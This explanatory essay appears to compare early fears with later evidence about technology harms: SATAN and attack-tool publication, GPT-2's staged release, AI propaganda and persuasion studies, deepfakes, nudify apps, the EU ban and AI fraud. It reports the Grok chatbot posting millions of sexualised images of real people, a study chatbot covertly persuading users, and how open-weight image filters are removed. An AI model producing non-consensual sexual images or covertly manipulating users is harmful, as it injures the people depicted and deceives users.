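| Random computers | 469 | 17.3% | 15.8% | 33.1% |

The prominent sites did about twice as badly as the random computers. Farmer thought this was mainly because they ran more services, each of which could have its own faults. He called the figures upper limits because he never tried to break in, and he did not present the work as a definitive statistical survey. A weak bank site did not mean that anyone could empty an account, since most such sites were little more than advertisements.

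Twenty months after SATAN's release, a free and famous program could still find weaknesses in most of the prominent sites. This casts some doubt on Farmer's prediction, although without a similar survey from before the release nobody can say whether security had improved. Parker's prediction is also in doubt, because intruders had the tool and plenty of targets, yet Howard estimated that a typical internet computer was involved in an incident only about once in 45 years. Intruders probably lacked a motive. Farmer described those of the time as generally benign and feared that this would change once there was money to steal online.

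### From SATAN to standard tools

By 1998 the publisher O'Reilly was promoting a handbook for administrators, *Protecting Networks with SATAN* (1998). That April Renaud Deraison released Nessus, a free scanner with design goals similar to SATAN's, according to USENIX's *Nessus* (2000). Nessus could also run real attacks to check whether a weakness was usable. Its first version checked for 50 weaknesses. By 2013 it was a commercial product, and Tenable's *Nessus Vulnerability Scanner used by more than 17,000 customers* (2013) listed the entire US Department of Defense among its users, though in 1995 the head of the department's computer security team had compared such a program to a gun in the hands of a child.

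In 2003, the security researcher H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a collection of working exploits, or ways to take advantage of software flaws. Professional testers use it to show a client that an intruder could get in, but criminals can use it too.

### The argument over publishing attack tools

Farmer argued for publishing SATAN because the security holes existed with or without it. Administrators had not installed the fixes already available for dozens of them. Restricting the program also might not have kept it from skilled criminals, since the hacker Kevin Mitnick had already stolen an early copy. A limited release would have left many honest administrators without a tool that at least one intruder had.

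The case against publishing such a tool is that it helps skilled intruders like Mitnick least. It saves the most effort for people who could not have found the weaknesses themselves, and there may be many more of them. Publication also sets a deadline for fixing the weaknesses, which some defenders can't meet. Eugene Spafford, who had supervised Farmer's earlier work at Purdue University, wondered whether the authors were helping people who couldn't protect themselves or using them to become famous.

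The harm a new attack tool does depends largely on whether a shortage of tools is holding attackers back and how quickly defenders fix security holes. In 1995, a lack of tools does not seem to have been the main obstacle for attackers, and defenders were slow to make fixes. A new tool could do much more harm when more money is at stake.

SATAN is also weak evidence about publishing exploits, because it reported weaknesses but did not exploit them. Counting attacks before and after an exploit is published would be a more direct test, but it would be misleading on its own. People tend to write exploits for flaws that matter, and criminals may attack those flaws anyway. Publishing an exploit can also help victims recognise attacks they had been missing, so recorded attacks rise even if real ones do not. A fair comparison would need a group of similar flaws whose exploits stayed private, and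 a way to detect attacks on both groups.

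## GPT-2: the text generator OpenAI held back in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 but released a small one, and larger ones followed. The release took nine months, compared with six weeks for SATAN in 1995, and outside researchers tested the model along the way, so there is better evidence about what happened with GPT-2.

### How GPT-2 produced text

OpenAI trained GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To filter out junk, the researchers used only pages linked from Reddit, a discussion site, in posts that had earned at least three points from other users. To generate text, the model calculates how likely each possible next word is, and the program picks one at random from the few most likely. The program then adds that word to the text and repeats the process, without checking whether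 any statement is true.

The Next Web, a technology news site, printed an example of GPT-2's output. Given two sentences about the theft of nuclear material from a train in Cincinnati, the model continued with a plausible news report that quoted an invented energy secretary. Other samples repeated themselves, changed the subject abruptly or described fires burning under water.

GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and training text. It surprised researchers by doing some tasks nobody had trained it for. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, it got 70.7% right. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%.

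### OpenAI's warning and the headlines

OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It listed misuses such as fake news and spam, and pointed out how easily people could steer such a model. After fine-tuning (a short period of extra training) on Amazon reviews, GPT-2 could write a review to match a chosen star rating and product category.

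The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from the press coverage. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's representatives later said that they hadn't known GPT-2 to be dangerous but weren't sure it was safe, and that they were more worried about text generators in general than about this one. OpenAI was partly to blame for the confusion. It had briefed selected journalists under embargo, and its material mixed news about GPT-2 with an argument about how to publish AI research.

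OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped that holding it back would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It also wanted the decision to serve as a case study for later releases. Jack Clark, then its policy director, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that AI researchers would one day need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed.

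### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI replaced its plan to withhold the full model with a plan to release larger and larger versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

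OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, so both these figures and the later ones are still used. From May, people who couldn't program could also try the model through a website called Talk to Transformer.

The pauses gave OpenAI time to watch how people used each version, and gave four universities and research centres time to study the larger ones. In surveys by Cornell University researchers, going from 355 to 774 million parameters raised the credibility score by 0.65, but doubling the size again added only 0.19. When it announced the final release, OpenAI gave this small increase as a reason to publish the full model. That is slightly odd as reassurance, because it also means the version already public was almost as convincing.

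In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would, so the study measured what a person and the model could do together. The model alone would probably have done worse.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but in August the company had estimated that a practical detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 posts are machine-written and that a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would flag 95 of the machine-written posts and 495 of the human-written ones, so people would have written more than four fifths of the flagged posts. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag nearly all of the machine-written posts and only about ten of the others.

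Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing and showed that it could produce propaganda for each ideology. But OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the model. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), but had found no working code, instructions or actual cases. It admitted that it could not know about every threat. Meanwhile, programmers were already using GPT-2 to complete lines of code.

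### Replication, then and now

By August 2019 OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, one of the people who recreated it, had only recently finished a master's degree. That month the chipmaker Nvidia trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2.

Other groups followed OpenAI's example for a while. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided against releasing the large GPT-2, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of a similar model, Grover. The delay therefore depended on voluntary restraint by several organisations, but by November others had released larger language models. OpenAI still finished its staged release, to give the field a complete test case.

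Karpathy estimates that the original training cost about $43,000. A company or a university laboratory could afford that, though few individuals could, which helps explain the replications. In 2024 Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672 on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. The $73 run in January 2026 took three hours on the same kind of machine, so most of the saving since 2024 came from better training methods.

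The fastest recorded run in RepoPilot's summary of Karpathy's nanochat project took 1.65 hours in March 2026. At the rental price Karpathy paid in January, that would cost about $40, less than a thousandth of the 2019 figure. These recent models match GPT-2's score on a set of tests but are not copies of it, a difference that would hardly matter to someone who wanted a text generator of that quality.

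### Publicity stunt, wasted effort or useful precedent

The AI researcher Matt Gardner accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Journalists had received the results early, but Gardner knew of no outside researchers who had seen the large model. Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, joked that every new human could also generate fake news, so perhaps people should stop having babies. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI had manipulated the press, intentionally or not. The complaint about access was fair, since outside experts could not check the warning. But a company can enjoy publicity and still be worried, so OpenAI's motives don't show whether the model was dangerous.

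Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said that staged release was not particularly useful for work so easy to replicate. Cohen argued that it did harm, because the models that produced machine-written text were also the best tools for recognising it, and withholding them slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI had partly dealt with this problem in May by publishing text from all four sizes of the model, about 250,000 samples for each setting. Researchers could train detectors on these samples without having the model, but they could not test how well a detector worked against the full model after it had been fine-tuned to evade detection.

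On the other side, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* rejected the comparison with Photoshop, which had also made fakes easier. It argued that fake media was easier to produce than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belongs, called the staged release a useful experiment that had shown how many details such decisions involve. Huyen agreed that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but doubted it deserved so much fanfare.

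Huyen was right about GPT-2, since the replications came within months. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, notes that some researchers still recommended staged release, but that it can fail quickly. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. According to The Decoder, most companies instead tested their models, added safeguards and then released them. Anthropic revived the practice of withholding a model in 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview.

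### Propaganda campaigns since GPT-2

OpenAI now reports regularly on covert political campaigns that use its products. In May 2024 it described five of them, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI disrupts threat actors that were using its AI models*, the campaigns used AI to improve their content and work faster, but still struggled to reach real people. In June 2026 OpenAI similarly found that a Chinese campaign against American data centres had got no meaningful attention beyond its own accounts.

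A Russian campaign that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 had more impact. Its operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI rated the campaign's impact at five, the second-highest level on a scale that researchers use for influence operations, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI had not given any campaign that rating before.

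AI contributed little to this success. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT*, the think tank's local employees produced most of its original content, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and sometimes asked it to find incidents they could falsely take credit for.

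Their most successful trick was old-fashioned, according to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). By their own account, they posed as an education authority in Peru and got some schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Polish news outlet reported on one event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested in response an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

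An Iranian campaign in the same report came closer to the fears of 2019. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish articles and write pitches to editors, and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. This combined two items on OpenAI's 2019 list, misleading articles and impersonation, but the operators still had to get past human editors. OpenAI found that campaigns placing stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those relying on fake social media accounts.

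All of this evidence is incomplete because OpenAI can only investigate its own users. Someone running an open-weight model on a private computer would never appear in its reports. OpenAI caught the Russian operators partly because they had used ChatGPT for their paperwork.

But evidence from outside OpenAI supports the same conclusion. Before the November 2026 US midterms, the research firm Graphika studied three groups of China-linked accounts and found that most of the attention they received came from their own circles. In CNA's report on AI ads and foreign meddling in the midterms, the political scientist Chong Ja Ian warned that some operations may not have been discovered yet. But a campaign that changes many people's minds has to reach many people, which makes it harder to hide than a small one.

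Political campaigns now use machine-written text openly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent over 3 million text messages to voters before the midterms and used chatbots to answer replies. The messages led to about 35,000 conversations, roughly one for every 86 texts.

### How persuasive AI has become

In experiments, current models are far more persuasive than those results suggest. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader for about 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted about something non-political. Champion debaters moved opinions by about 8 points and AI by about 13. AI also raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers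 did.

The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. This supports part of the fear about GPT-2, because a machine that quickly produces plausible statements can persuade people whether or not the statements are true.

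But the participants had agreed to talk, and most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether AI can persuade people who have not agreed to a debate. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for the policy by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open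 conversation changed it by 21.

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because people outside an experiment can choose not to talk to a chatbot in this way. However, their experiment covers one kind of issue over two months, and a one-point shift could still decide a very close election if most voters used the same slanted chatbot. That threat differs from the one OpenAI described in 2019 because it would require control of a popular service.

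Cost estimates also suggest that reaching people is the main obstacle. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI makes writing the text almost free but lowers the total cost by only a quarter to a half. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, compared the experiments with events outside the laboratory and found no evidence of large-scale AI persuasion.

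### Wrong, early or aimed at the wrong model

The fear was wrong about GPT-2 itself. The feared harms did not appear even after OpenAI published the full model, so its caution cannot explain their absence. Some spam or fake reviews may have gone unnoticed, but a large volume of them would have been hard to miss.

OpenAI's warning was partly right as a forecast about later models, but it came several years early. Propagandists now use AI to write articles under invented names, with models far better than GPT-2.

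OpenAI's larger mistake was to expect that automated writing would make disinformation campaigns much easier. A text generator lets a propagandist produce more text, but this helps little if nobody reads it. The Russian operators had ChatGPT and still recruited people to write for them, which gave them a credible front.

The fears of 2019 were also mostly about text that people come across, such as articles, posts and emails. The largest effects measured since then come from long conversations that people choose to have. OpenAI mentioned "more capable dialogue agents" in its GPT-2 announcement, but as one of the benefits.

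## Synthetic faces, images and voices

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording of a person, made or altered with AI. The name comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who opened a forum in November 2017 for putting the faces of famous actresses into pornographic videos. Most of the public worry was about politics, as with GPT-2 and written propaganda.

### From a Reddit forum to a phone app

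The forum's face-swap software learned from hundreds of pictures of an actress. One part reduced any face to a short description of its expression, angle and lighting, and another learned to draw the actress from such a description. Given a video of somebody else, the software could then draw the actress with that person's expression in each frame.

Reddit closed the forum in February 2018, but the code was free to download and volunteers kept improving it. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the tools and services available by the following year. Many face-swap apps still required programming skill and a powerful graphics processor. People who had neither could pay a website as little as $2.99 for a video, though one such site needed 250 photographs of the target and two days to make one. Cloned speech cost $10 for 50 words.

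In June 2019 an app called DeepNude made fake nudes much easier to produce. It turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds, and a licence cost $50. The makers withdrew the app within days, after a critical article brought more visitors than their servers could handle. They said the world was not ready for it. By then other people had copies, and two new websites soon offered what they called an improved version. One of them charged $1 a photo.

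OpenAI was more careful with DALL-E 2, a model that made pictures from written descriptions. When the company announced it in April 2022, users had to join a waiting list, and the rules forbade sexual and political images. Four months later Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a comparable generator that ran on a good gaming PC.

OpenAI's caution did not delay public access to voice cloning. In March 2024 it announced Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from a 15-second recording, but gave access only to a few partners. Rivals such as ElevenLabs were already selling voice cloning to the public. In January of that year, a street magician from New Orleans had faked a recording of President Biden telling people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. He said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

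By 2026 such tools were ordinary features of phones and editing software. Photoshop can add or replace objects from a typed request, and app stores offer face-swap apps for pranking friends. Many of these apps can also make fake nudes. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* reports that face-swap apps without proper safeguards had almost 60 million downloads from Google's store alone.

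### How an image generator works, and how its filters come off

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are both "diffusion models", a name that has nothing to do with the spread of technology. In training, the program takes a captioned picture and mixes it with random noise:

noisy picture = √a × original picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a runs from 1, which leaves the picture clean, down to 0, which leaves only noise. A neural network takes the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise. Its estimates become good after training on a great many pictures.

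To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and a description. The network estimates the noise, and the program removes a little of it. These two steps repeat, typically a few dozen times, until a picture matching the description remains.

This process works the same way for permitted and forbidden pictures. A developer can block requests containing certain words, have a second program inspect each result, or leave nudes out of the training pictures. Users of a closed model can try to get around these safeguards but can't remove them. With an open-weight model, the word filter and the inspection program are separate code that the user can delete. Making up for missing training pictures takes more work, but a user can fine-tune the model on new ones, including a couple of dozen photographs of one person. Once someone has posted an unrestricted version online, others can use it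 without repeating the work.

### The fear that fakes would swing elections

Giorgio Patrini, chief executive of Deeptrace, wrote in the company's 2019 survey that the belief in video and audio as reliable records of reality was "no longer tenable". The survey also quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who thought it only a matter of time before someone used deepfakes to try to manipulate an election. Deeptrace developed detection technology, so it had a commercial interest in the warning, but many others shared the fear. Tech Brew (2019) reported that experts were worried about a propaganda "superweapon", and that California had just outlawed deepfakes of political candidates within 60 days of an election.

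The fear was strongest before the elections of 2024. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), the American presidential race was supposed to be the "first AI election", in which voters would see large numbers of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk.

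### What the audits of 2024 found

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. They judged whether the people behind each case meant to deceive anyone, and estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Some of these were parodies, and others were chatbots' wrong answers to voters' questions. Candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, 19 of which seemed intended only to improve the material. One Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters.

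The other 39 cases were deceptive, including four financial scams. But a forger could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most, by hiring an actor, a video editor or a Photoshop expert. The News Literacy Project, which recorded false claims about the American election, found seven times as many crude "cheap fakes" as AI-generated ones. One cheap fake slowed down a speech to make Kamala Harris seem to slur her words.

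King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024) gives an early count of AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections. Some of the 112 had not taken place yet, so the count is less reassuring than it sounds. For the British general election in July 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, confirmed just 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports their conclusion that such material had no meaningful effect on the British, French or European Parliament results.

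The Alan Turing Institute's final report, quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), found far more viral AI disinformation in the American campaign, including networks of automated accounts posing as American voters, though the amount was "still relatively moderate". Again the researchers found no measurable effect on the result. In evidence to the British Parliament, the institute gave two reasons for the lack of effect. AI produced little misleading content compared with politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes mostly agreed with them already.

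Both audits counted fakes that somebody had noticed, so they probably missed many in private messages. Another list of election deepfakes, begun in September 2023, had 133 entries. Finding no measurable effect is weak evidence because nobody can rerun an election without the fakes. *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) describes the Turing researchers' proposal to make social media platforms share data on disinformation campaigns, which would help find fakes the audits missed but wouldn't show how an election would have gone without them. Still, people had predicted a flood of fakes, and researchers who looked for them found a few dozen cases here and there.

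### The American midterms of 2026

AI-generated campaign material was much more common in the 2026 US midterms than in the 2024 elections. The Wesleyan Media Project estimates that campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the midterms, as reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (KPBS, 2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts this at more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle, which implies about $60,000 in 2024.

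Many of the ads were too absurd to fool anyone. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, and other left-wing politicians in bronze armour, hiding inside a Trojan horse with a banner reading "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political consultants and other creators usually make their use of AI obvious, or use it to flatter their own side, because deception could bring lawsuits and damage their reputation. Yet Ridout and Franz (2026) point out in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* that many of the ads carried no notice that AI had made them.

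More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, and analysts interviewed by KPBS thought the ads had done little to sway voters. James Talarico, one of the most frequently deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas, according to Javaid (2026). These results are weak evidence that the ads had little effect, because Republicans had a bad election generally and might have done even worse without them.

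More convincing fakes may be harder to deal with. In Brazil, researchers found at least 40 viral AI-generated political videos and images between February and June 2026, before the official campaign began. Detection tools often failed to identify them, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026).

### Sexual images made without consent

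Ajder and colleagues warned about the threat to democracy in their 2019 Deeptrace survey, but 96% of the 14,678 deepfake videos they found online were pornographic. The total had been 7,964 seven months earlier. All the pornographic videos they analysed showed women, nearly always actresses or musicians. The survey covered only the English-speaking internet, and Ajder acknowledged gaps in the data to IEEE Spectrum, but the gaps would have to be enormous to change the finding that most deepfakes were pornographic. The law professor Danielle Citron told Deeptrace that pornographic deepfakes could make it difficult for victims to stay online, keep a job and feel safe.

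The largest measured episode by far involved Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. On 31 December 2025, Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Users then asked Grok in large numbers to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

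Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of these images, one to find women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 1.8 million of the full set, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed 65% as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million images of men, women and children.

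Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. The Center included men, and it counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It also did not examine the original photographs or establish whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on 101 in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by about a fifth. Even by the lower overall figure, Grok posted an average of about 43,000 sexualised images of women every five hours. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, though the comparison is loose because a video takes more work than a still picture.

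The targets were similar to those of 2019, but now included ordinary users of X as well as celebrities. In a sample of 1,625 abusive requests to Grok, 72% concerned women and 98% of those were sexual, according to the Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd*.

Software that undressed women in photographs had existed since 2019. Grok let anyone on X do this by replying to a photograph, and other users could see the result. This did not depend on open weights, because Grok ran on its developer's servers. The number of images fell significantly when X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January. X later blocked images of real people in revealing clothing, but Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual images in private.

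Specialised "nudify" apps are also easy to find. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found more than 100 in Apple's and Google's stores, and each company removed more than two dozen, according to the group's *Dangerous by Design*. eWeek's *Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as ‘Nudify’ Apps Hit 483M Downloads* reports that the apps found in the group's second search had 483 million downloads and $122 million in lifetime revenue between them. Some of those downloads were surely harmless, since apps that can undress someone may have other uses. Advertising is harder to excuse, and Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found that more than half of those ads promoted websites or publishers that its journalists had already reported to Meta.

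### The European ban

The European Union agreed to ban such systems after the outrage over Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban covers the tools themselves and has applied since 2 December 2026. Existing EU law dealt mainly with how platforms spread the images, as Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch point out.

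The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that make child sexual abuse material. A company may not offer a system intended for either purpose. It also may not offer a general-purpose system that predictably produces such material without significant technical modification, unless it has taken reasonable steps to prevent this. An open-weight model that makes fake nudes only after somebody retrains it may therefore be legal, even though the retrained version is illegal.

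The ban leaves out pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered. Many of Grok's images put women in bikinis, so the ban would apply to only some of them. The ban on use applies only to "deployers", which in EU law excludes people using AI for private purposes. But someone who makes a fake nude at home may still be breaking national criminal law.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the ban's first day, the European Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services. This request may matter more than the fines, because a small developer outside Europe can ignore a regulator but still needs an app store or advertising to find customers. The law professor Philipp Hacker, quoted in Entrevue's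 *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects the ban to make such images harder to produce and to push large companies to improve their safeguards.

### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

Criminals were reportedly using synthetic voices against businesses by 2019, but the FBI first published separate figures for AI-related fraud in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion that Americans reported losing to internet crime that year.

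| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Fake business emails and payment requests | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million |
| All types, including others | 22,364 | $893.3 million |

The best-known voice fraud is a call from a supposed grandchild in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to such "distress" scams, which the table includes under romance and confidence. Investment scams cost over a hundred times as much. The criminals behind them use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once and to make videos of celebrities recommending a fake investment.

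The $893 million covers more than deepfakes, because the FBI adds the "AI Related" label to complaints about other crimes, including those that involved chatbot messages or invented profiles. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* explains that the figure also depends on victims mentioning AI. It can therefore miss fakes that were convincing enough to go unnoticed. The FBI suspects that AI played a part in more of the $8 billion lost to investment scams than victims reported.

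The Consumer Federation of America estimates the real cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the reported losses. The federation seems to have scaled up both figures in the same way to account for unreported crime. If so, its estimate adds no information about AI beyond the FBI's figure.

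### Right about the technology, wrong about the victims

In 2019 OpenAI's Jack Clark correctly predicted in the Deeptrace survey that deepfakes would soon become better, cheaper and easier to make. So far, the measured harm has fallen mostly on women and on people cheated out of their savings, rather than on the voters and democratic institutions that some people expected to be the main victims. Cox had already reported for Vice in 2019 that people were using deepfakes to harass women rather than to spread disinformation.

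One reason is that these harms depend on belief to different degrees. To swing an election, a fake has to reach many undecided voters and convince them before opponents or journalists expose it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI makes fakes cheaper to produce but does not make more people want to believe them. A fraudster only has to convince one person for long enough to send the money. A fake nude can humiliate a woman even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Politicians are also targets. A German think tank's study, which Entrevue cites, linked fifty European parliamentarians to deepfake pornography.

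People who still worry about deepfakes in politics argue that they slowly erode trust, and that counting fakes or votes will not detect this damage. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University researcher who has studied thousands of political deepfakes, warned of this erosion in The Express Tribune (2026). According to DIGIT, the Turing Institute's researchers also feared that AI-generated threats and the hype around them were eroding trust.

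President Ali Bongo of Gabon had been out of sight for months when the government released a video of his New Year's address at the end of 2018. He looked odd, and many people called the video a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup, citing his appearance as proof that something was wrong with him. Forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation, and the government later said that he had suffered a stroke. Politicians can also dismiss genuine recordings as fake, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". Kapoor and Narayanan count this among the real dangers of AI, though they reject most fears about AI in elections.

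Such a loss of trust is hard to measure because polarisation and the decline of newspapers have also made people more suspicious, and there is no similar country without deepfakes for comparison. In a Pew survey from September 2025, cited in Capital News Service's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026), more than half of Americans were not confident that they could detect AI-generated content. This doubt may be damaging distrust or sensible caution. Testing each year how often people dismiss real recordings would be more informative.

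## AI that reads medical images

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from X-rays and other scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that AI would be better at their work within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, Fortune). Ten years later, software can find many diseases in scans, and most British radiology departments use some of it, but radiologists are in short supply.

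### Hinton's forecast and his correction

Gans, an economist who was there, remembers that Hinton shared the stage with two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, and that neither objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The advice was riskier because training a radiologist in Britain takes nearly six years. A country that followed it in 2016 would have had almost no newly qualified radiologists from about 2022, so AI would have needed to do the whole job by then.

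In an email quoted in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025), Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to interpret most scans within a few years. He therefore conceded more than the timing, because that combination still requires trained radiologists.

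### What the software does

Developers train a neural network on scans that experts have labelled. Given a new mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), a typical program outlines suspicious areas, scores each one for how likely it is to be cancer, and flags any that score above a chosen threshold. Other programs rank whole scans, so a radiologist sees a probable stroke before a routine check-up.

CheXNet, a free program released in 2017, detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. It was trained on more than 100,000 X-rays and could run on one consumer graphics processor. But most such programs detect only one condition in one type of scan. Mousa estimates that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

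### Why a high score can fall at another hospital

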